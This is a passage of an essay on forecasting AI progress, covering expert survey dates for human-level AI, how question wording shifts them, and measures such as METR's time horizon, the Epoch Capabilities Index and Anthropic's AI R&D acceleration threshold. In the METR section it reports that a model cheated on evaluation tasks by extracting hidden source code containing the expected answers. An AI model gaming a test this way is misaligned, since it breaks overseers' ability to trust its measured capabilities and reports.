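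Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would think AGI by 2050 only 40 percent likely. The average dates in the 2015 board survey also left out everyone who answered "never", while AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years in its 2023 survey. Dates from these three surveys can't be compared without allowing for these differences.

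### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, specifically when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the date by which respondents as a group thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
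| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The gap makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what causes the gap. They point out that respondents asked about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made these respondents more cautious.

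The 75-year difference is larger than any that Grace and colleagues stressed between groups of respondents in 2016. The largest of those was between regions, with people who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 44 years earlier than those who took it in North America.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for dates or probabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The others gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers imply a 50 percent chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's imply the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. The researchers reached the published date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves from both groups. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of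 AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

A less demanding definition gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. The median answer falls around 2030, about twenty years before the Forecasting Research Institute's date. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the two groups were different and an online poll of 103 is a weak sample.

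It's also hard to tell which way the choice of respondents biases the larger surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds its respondents.

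### From human level to vastly better

One of AI Impacts' questions is closely related to the argument about fast crossings. Respondents assume that HLMI exists, then estimate the chance that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years later.

The median answer to the two-year question was 10 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median answer to the thirty-year question was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in both later surveys. Opinions varied a lot. In 2016, a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less to the two-year question, and another quarter answered 25 percent or more.

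Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast date for HLMI 13 years earlier but left both of these medians unchanged. They expected AI to match people sooner, but not to get far ahead of them any faster after that.

AlphaGo probably led the best human Go players by at least 500 Elo points within a year of beating Lee Sedol. If AI improved that quickly at every task, the right answer to the two-year question would be close to 100 percent. Chess, where programs pulled ahead over more than a decade, fits the survey answers better.

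But neither game is a fair comparison, because HLMI only arrives when AI passes people at the last task. Suppose AI passes people at one task after another, at an even rate from 2030 to 2050, and always takes three years to go from slightly better to vastly better. HLMI then arrives in 2050, when AI is already vastly better at 85 percent of tasks, and AI becomes vastly better at the rest by 2053. Someone who foresaw this would answer zero percent to the two-year question, even though AI never spent more than three years near human level at any task. If the change from slightly to vastly better took one year, as in Go, the same person would answer 100 percent.

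The answer therefore depends on the tasks AI learns last, which may be the ones least like Go if they include physical work. Some jobs may also leave little room to improve on a good human worker, as draughts did, in which case AI could never be vastly better at every job. The question also included no threshold for "vastly" better.

For these reasons, the median of 10 percent is weak evidence against fast crossings in single tasks. It does suggest that most researchers don't expect AI to leap ahead of humans at everything soon after HLMI. Still, in 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

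### Forecasts that have come due

In the 2016 survey, researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. One was for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played, and the median answer was 17.6 years, or late 2033. A reader who misses the limit on training games could mistake this for a very bad forecast, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol seven weeks before the survey opened. Grace and colleagues put Lee's total at about 50,000 games. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million, nearly 600 times as many, so its wins don't meet the milestone.

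The item limits practice, so it tests how efficiently a program learns, and its median forecast date is still seven years away. Without that limit, AI had already met the milestone before anyone answered.

The StarCraft milestone depends on which players the program has to beat. The median forecast was that AI would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time by 2022. In 2018, AlphaStar beat a professional some way below the top, which doesn't settle whether AI has reached the milestone.

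Forecasts of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad are easier to score, because Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal threshold in July 2025. In late 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournaments in 2022, superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent.

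The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% or more | 0.71 or less |

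A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The forecasts' worse scores are only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with an 8 percent chance happen about one time in twelve, and this was a single event. Still, all four forecasts favored the wrong outcome. Nobody had to argue much about whether AI had reached the standard, because the contest already fixed the problems, the time limit and the marking.

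The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave late dates for other kinds of mental work. Their median forecast for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest was 2050, which now looks decades too late given the Olympiad result and the near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2026, though neither is the Putnam. They expected automating their own job to take even longer, with median dates between about 2096 and 2140 depending on where respondents had studied. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years.

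Researchers surveyed in 2016 were too hopeful about some physical work. Their median date for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothes-shop worker was around the start of 2022, but robots were still failing at most household tasks in 2026. So we can't correct these forecasts by moving them all earlier. Grace and colleagues found that by the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers had pushed back their dates for 15 of the 18 tasks carried over from 2016.

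### Which humans?

The milestones on the 2016 list use different human standards. They include translating about as well as an untrained person who speaks both languages, playing a random computer game as well as a novice, beating professional game testers at Atari games, and outrunning the fastest human runners through a city. People might call any of these "human level", but programs could reach one decades before another.

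The number of people tested matters too. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its test. That is some evidence about typical radiologists, but four people are far too few to show how good the best ones are.

Whether AI or humans do better can depend on how much time is allowed. In the AI Index's research-engineering comparison, AI beat the experts over two hours but lost to them over 32 hours.

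Human level also depends on which tools people may use. The doctors in the Microsoft diagnosis study, for example, had none. The definition of HLMI requires the machines to work "unaided" but doesn't specify whether the human workers can use AI. If they can, they improve whenever AI does, and HLMI arrives only when a person with AI does no better than AI alone. If they can't, HLMI could arrive much sooner. Two researchers who agree completely about the future of AI could give very different dates if one imagines a translator with a dictionary and the other a translator with a chatbot.

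Groups are also better than individuals. Suppose an expert can answer 65 percent of the questions in a field, and three such experts make independent mistakes. If they always recognise a right answer when one of them finds it, together they will score

1 − 0.35³ = 0.96.

A model that scores 80 percent on a test could do better than each of three experts but much worse than the three together. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard, so a real group would gain less from working together. But companies and hospitals do a lot of their work in groups, while most tests compare the model with one person at a time.

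### Go players after AlphaGo

Even a carefully chosen human baseline can change. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to estimate how much the player's choice lowered the chance of winning compared with the program's choice.

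The quality of professional Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong Go programs became available. The comparison controls for differences between players, so weaker professionals leaving the game can't fully explain the rise.

Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier. Before 2016, a move that began a sequence nobody had played before was usually slightly worse than other moves, by 0.61 points on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, because such moves had improved nearly twice as much as other moves.

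Professionals may just have memorised the openings the program plays most often. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked at the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that those had improved too. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before. Memorising may explain part of the improvement, but it can't easily explain these results.

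The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw AI play. The study also uses KataGo to judge play, so players who picked up KataGo's habits may look slightly better than they are. Even so, it's hard to think of a reason other than AI for play to improve so suddenly after staying flat for 66 years.

This improvement came after AI passed the best Go players, so it doesn't change the date when that happened, but it does affect any later measurement of AI's lead. The champion Shin Jin-seo had trained with AI for years when he played KataGo in 2026. A program unchanged since 2017 would have a smaller lead over him than over the 2017 champion. In work where people learn from AI while it is still catching up, their improvement could delay the date when AI passes them.

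### The case for comparing AI with people

Comparisons with humans are useful because most work has no Elo rating, and people immediately understand a comparison with a doctor or a translator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is rough because of the problems with that test's human baseline, but a bare score of 96 percent would mean nothing to most people. Even AlphaGo's ratings could be connected to human play only through its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

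Human comparisons also suit questions about jobs. "Better and more cheaply than human workers" is close to what an employer wants to know before replacing someone. A haulage company can replace its drivers once a program drives well enough at a lower cost, if the law allows it. Whether the program later becomes ten times better makes little difference to those drivers. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027, work in a shop by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. If accurate, dates like these would be far more useful to someone choosing a career than a forecast of HLMI.

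Matching human performance can have large effects even if AI soon surpasses it, most of all in AI research, where it might set off an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies, but even a sceptic has reason to want to know when AI will be able to do AI research.

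A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before HLMI or full automation arrived, so the forecast dates for those milestones are of little use for judging the danger. This is a good objection to milestones that require AI to do every task or every job. It is weaker against a forecast about one job, such as AI researcher, where forecasters can specify in advance whom the system has to match, how long the system and the humans get, and what tools they may use.

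If AI passes human level quickly, these forecasts are more useful in one way. Suppose AI takes only a year to go from matching people to being far better. A good forecast of when it will match them then also predicts when it will be far ahead, to within a year. That error is small next to the 56 years between the two dates in AI Impacts' latest survey. But a government that waited until AI had matched people before preparing would have only that year left.

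## What can forecasters measure instead?

The milestone "AI matches the best human" can have the same date for two systems that improve at very different rates. Suppose both match the best human player of some game on the same day, but one then gains 100 Elo points a year and the other gains 1,000. A year later, the first can expect to score 64 percent against that player and the second 99.7 percent. The slower system needs four years to build a 400-point Elo lead, and the faster one needs less than five months.

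A forecaster could have told the two apart beforehand. If each had been improving at a steady rate, one was 100 points short a year before it reached human level, and the other was 1,000 points short. To predict what happens after human level, a forecaster needs to know how good the system is now and how fast it is improving, and needs a measure that still works once the system is better than every human. Elo ratings provide all of this for board games. There are several candidate measures for general-purpose AI, but each has serious faults.

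### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A METR follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), put the more recent doubling time at possibly four months.

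The method is as follows, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average.
2. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean.
3. The model tries each task six times, and a program marks the results.
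4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6 (invented numbers), the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model's 80 percent horizon is only about 26 minutes.

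This is the Elo formula with a task in place of an opponent, so the scale has no maximum. In practice, the available tasks limit how far it can measure. When a model completes nearly every task, the position of the whole curve depends on its few failures, and one faulty task can change the estimate a lot. This is why METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Newman, who proposed much the same measure in Second Thoughts in 2023, pointed out that timing a person on a one-month task takes a month of work for a single data point.

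OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for the model depending on how it counted those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
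| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The top and bottom figures in the table differ by a factor of 24, or between four and five doublings. At four months a doubling, that is about a year and a half of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other tests and the long-run trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

In November 2026 METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its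 staff considered none of the results useful.

A doubling of the time horizon can also represent much less improvement in one part of the scale than in another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress in the way that a gain of 100 Elo points a year does.

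### Whose hours?

The time horizon still depends on human performance, because it is measured in the hours people take to complete tasks. METR's contractors are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires and says its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 percent of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

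The human hours would also shrink if the contractors could use AI. If they then finished every task in a quarter of the time, a model with an eight-hour horizon would drop to two hours without having changed. Any human baseline has this problem, but it does less harm here because the hours serve as a unit of measurement rather than a target. A forecaster can still follow a trend as long as METR keeps the original timings.

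Reading METR's time horizons as hours of real work does more harm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. Naam estimates that on real work, models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's reported figure because Naam adjusted for vague instructions and broken tools.

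Part of that gap comes from comparing a newcomer's hours with those of someone who knows the work. Naam says people have put this difference at up to tenfold. The rest probably comes from how messy real projects are. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark will be a poor guide to how fast the real-work horizon is growing as well as to its level, which is a bigger problem for forecasters than a constant gap would be.

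### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach and joins the results of many tests into one number. No single test can follow models for long before the best of them saturate it, and no model has taken every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. A model's expected score on a test is

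1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability.

This method can compare models that took different sets of tests. Suppose an older model scores 90 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a hard one, while a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 90 percent. If scores rise equally sharply with ability on both tests, the newer model is as far above the older one as the hard test is above the easy one. The scale can be extended as long as someone keeps writing harder tests.

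According to Epoch, the best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Its earlier calculation gave about 15, and the increase from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year.

ECI points mean little by themselves. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining so many tests, because the index isn't tied to anything outside them, such as working time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or every four months, which agrees with METR's faster trend. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because the rule came from models on METR's own chart.

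The index also depends on which tests go into it. Most of them have answers that a computer can check, so ECI could rise quickly even if models improved slowly at work that is hard to grade. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies too, because another reasonable choice of tests might rank the same models differently.

For tracking the general pace of progress, though, ECI is probably the best of these measures. It draws on many tests, so cheating or a faulty answer key on one of them does less damage than it did to Sol's time horizon.

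### Scales without a human score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went much further in 2007, in *Universal Intelligence*, and defined intelligence without mentioning people at all. They rate an agent by how well it does in every possible environment, where an environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to actions with observations and rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is one environment. The sum covers all of them.
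- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.

Simple environments count the most. An environment that can be described by a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. An agent scores well by learning quickly in many simple environments, and human level has no special place in the formula.

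Nobody can use universal intelligence directly, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can change the ratings so drastically that they called the measure entirely subjective. Legg and Joel Veness had already built a computable approximation in 2011, which samples short programs at random, and used it to rank some simple learning algorithms. Universal intelligence is a good answer to doubts that "far beyond human" could mean anything outside games, but it gives forecasters no trend to follow.

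*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, sets out a more practical scheme. It has 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and beyond. A language model uses written descriptions of the levels to rate thousands of existing test questions. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

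With these profiles they could predict whether a system would get a particular question right, including questions from tests it hadn't yet taken. This is an advantage over a single index, because two models with the same average can fail at different things. However, newer models have since overtaken the 15 in the study, and an open top level is useful only if someone has questions hard enough to reach it. People also wrote the descriptions of the levels, so the scale still depends on human ideas of what makes a question difficult, even though it includes no human scores.

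OpenAI has proposed another measure that doesn't use human scores, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower is better, and a model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers use it to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

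Perplexity covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed nearly everything that training by reward added in between, but would have seen the large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity is harder to compare between companies, because companies divide text into pieces differently and test on different material.

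### Transformative AI

Forecasters can also avoid the human standard by basing a threshold on AI's effects on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, and beating people at every test would not be enough by itself.

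The definition fits the question many people care about, but it is hard to apply. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution itself began. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, later gave a numerical version, roughly a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy. At 3 percent a year the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 percent in under three. A change of that size would be obvious, but by the time statisticians had confirmed it, most of the chance to prepare would be gone.

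Economic growth, like a board appointment, depends on law and on how quickly firms adopt new tools, so it is weak evidence of how capable the best system is. Transformative AI is therefore a poor warning signal, though it works well as a target for long-range forecasts.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic uses a threshold that should give earlier warning. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely.

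In the two-system example, this test would check for a change in the slope. It directly measures whether progress is getting faster, and it works the same way for models above and below human level.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. Estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September document on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7 times.

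METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace was around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

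Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold depends on how one counts. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks it has. But the threshold is for AI's contribution alone to double the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Both inputs are too uncertain to settle the question, but the calculation shows that people can disagree about whether even a simple numerical threshold has been reached.

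The published evidence is also thin. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that the index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Companies can spend money on more than training compute, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's.

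Other ways of measuring the speed-up are worse. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that revealed little about the overall risk. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and code is only part of research.

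In *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said of the METR report that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". A rough measure of the speed-up is still worth having, because an error of a few tenths matters less than learning a year late that the pace has doubled.

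This test also has a human reference, because its baseline is Anthropic's pace before October 2025, when people did most of the research. As AI takes over more of the work, that baseline will reflect a way of doing research that no longer exists.

### Newman's list

Newman looked for milestones that would show progress before the economy changed. In Second Thoughts he named four abilities that he thought stood between the AI of 2023 and large effects on the world: exploratory work, long-term memory, creative insight and robust reasoning. He then suggested real tasks that need them, among them:

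- fixing the problems that open-source software projects list in public
- doing the jobs people advertise on freelance sites
- acting as an executive assistant
- deciding whether to refund an upset customer
- writing a good novel
- doing the laundry in a house the robot has never seen

The refund task is harder than it sounds. Newman imagines a customer who claims to be a wizard whose spell obliges the company to pay. A business that let a model handle such conversations without extra supervision would show real trust in its reasoning.

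The software task is a flawed measure, even though the work is useful and the share of problems an AI can fix rises gradually. Once AI can fix the easy problems, people use it to fix them, and only the hard ones stay on the list. The share of open problems that AI can solve may therefore stay near zero however good AI gets. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting", and freelance work has the same fault.

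Newman considered freezing a set of problems at one date, but worried that the solutions would leak into training data. SWE-bench used a frozen set, and researchers later found signs that its solutions had leaked this way. David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested counting the problems that AI had already closed without human help. That count measures AI tools as a whole some time after the fact, but forecasters can't use it to rate a new model.

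Newman concluded that only the laundry task and a top score in the Putnam mathematics contest met all his requirements. Both are clear and hard to fake. But the laundry task is pass-or-fail and the Putnam has a maximum score, so neither would distinguish between the two systems described at the start of this section. Newman's tasks are better for checking whether a high score on some index has turned into an ability people can use.

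### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

| Question | Most suitable measure | Where human reference remains |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the best models improving in general? | Epoch Capabilities Index | People choose and write the tests |
| How long a software task can a model finish alone? | METR's time horizon | Contractors' working hours |
| Which questions will a particular model get wrong? | Task-demand scales | People describe the levels |
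| Is the first stage of training still improving? | Perplexity, within one company | Much of the text is human writing |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Anthropic's twofold test | The pace when people did most of the work |
| Has AI changed the economy? | Transformative AI | Growth before AI |
| Can AI do a certain kind of useful work? | Newman's tasks | The work is now done by people |
| Can "far beyond human" have a precise meaning? | Universal intelligence | None in the formula |

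For someone deciding whether to replace a worker, a comparison with that worker is still more useful than anything in the table.

A forecast on an open-ended scale can include the rate of progress. For example, the best ECI score was 167 in September 2026, and at 14 to 16 points a year it should be 181 to 183 in September 2027. A score of 195 would mean the yearly gain had almost doubled, and 172 would mean it had fallen by about two-thirds. Either result would help a forecaster predict progress in the following year, which the date of a first AI director would not.
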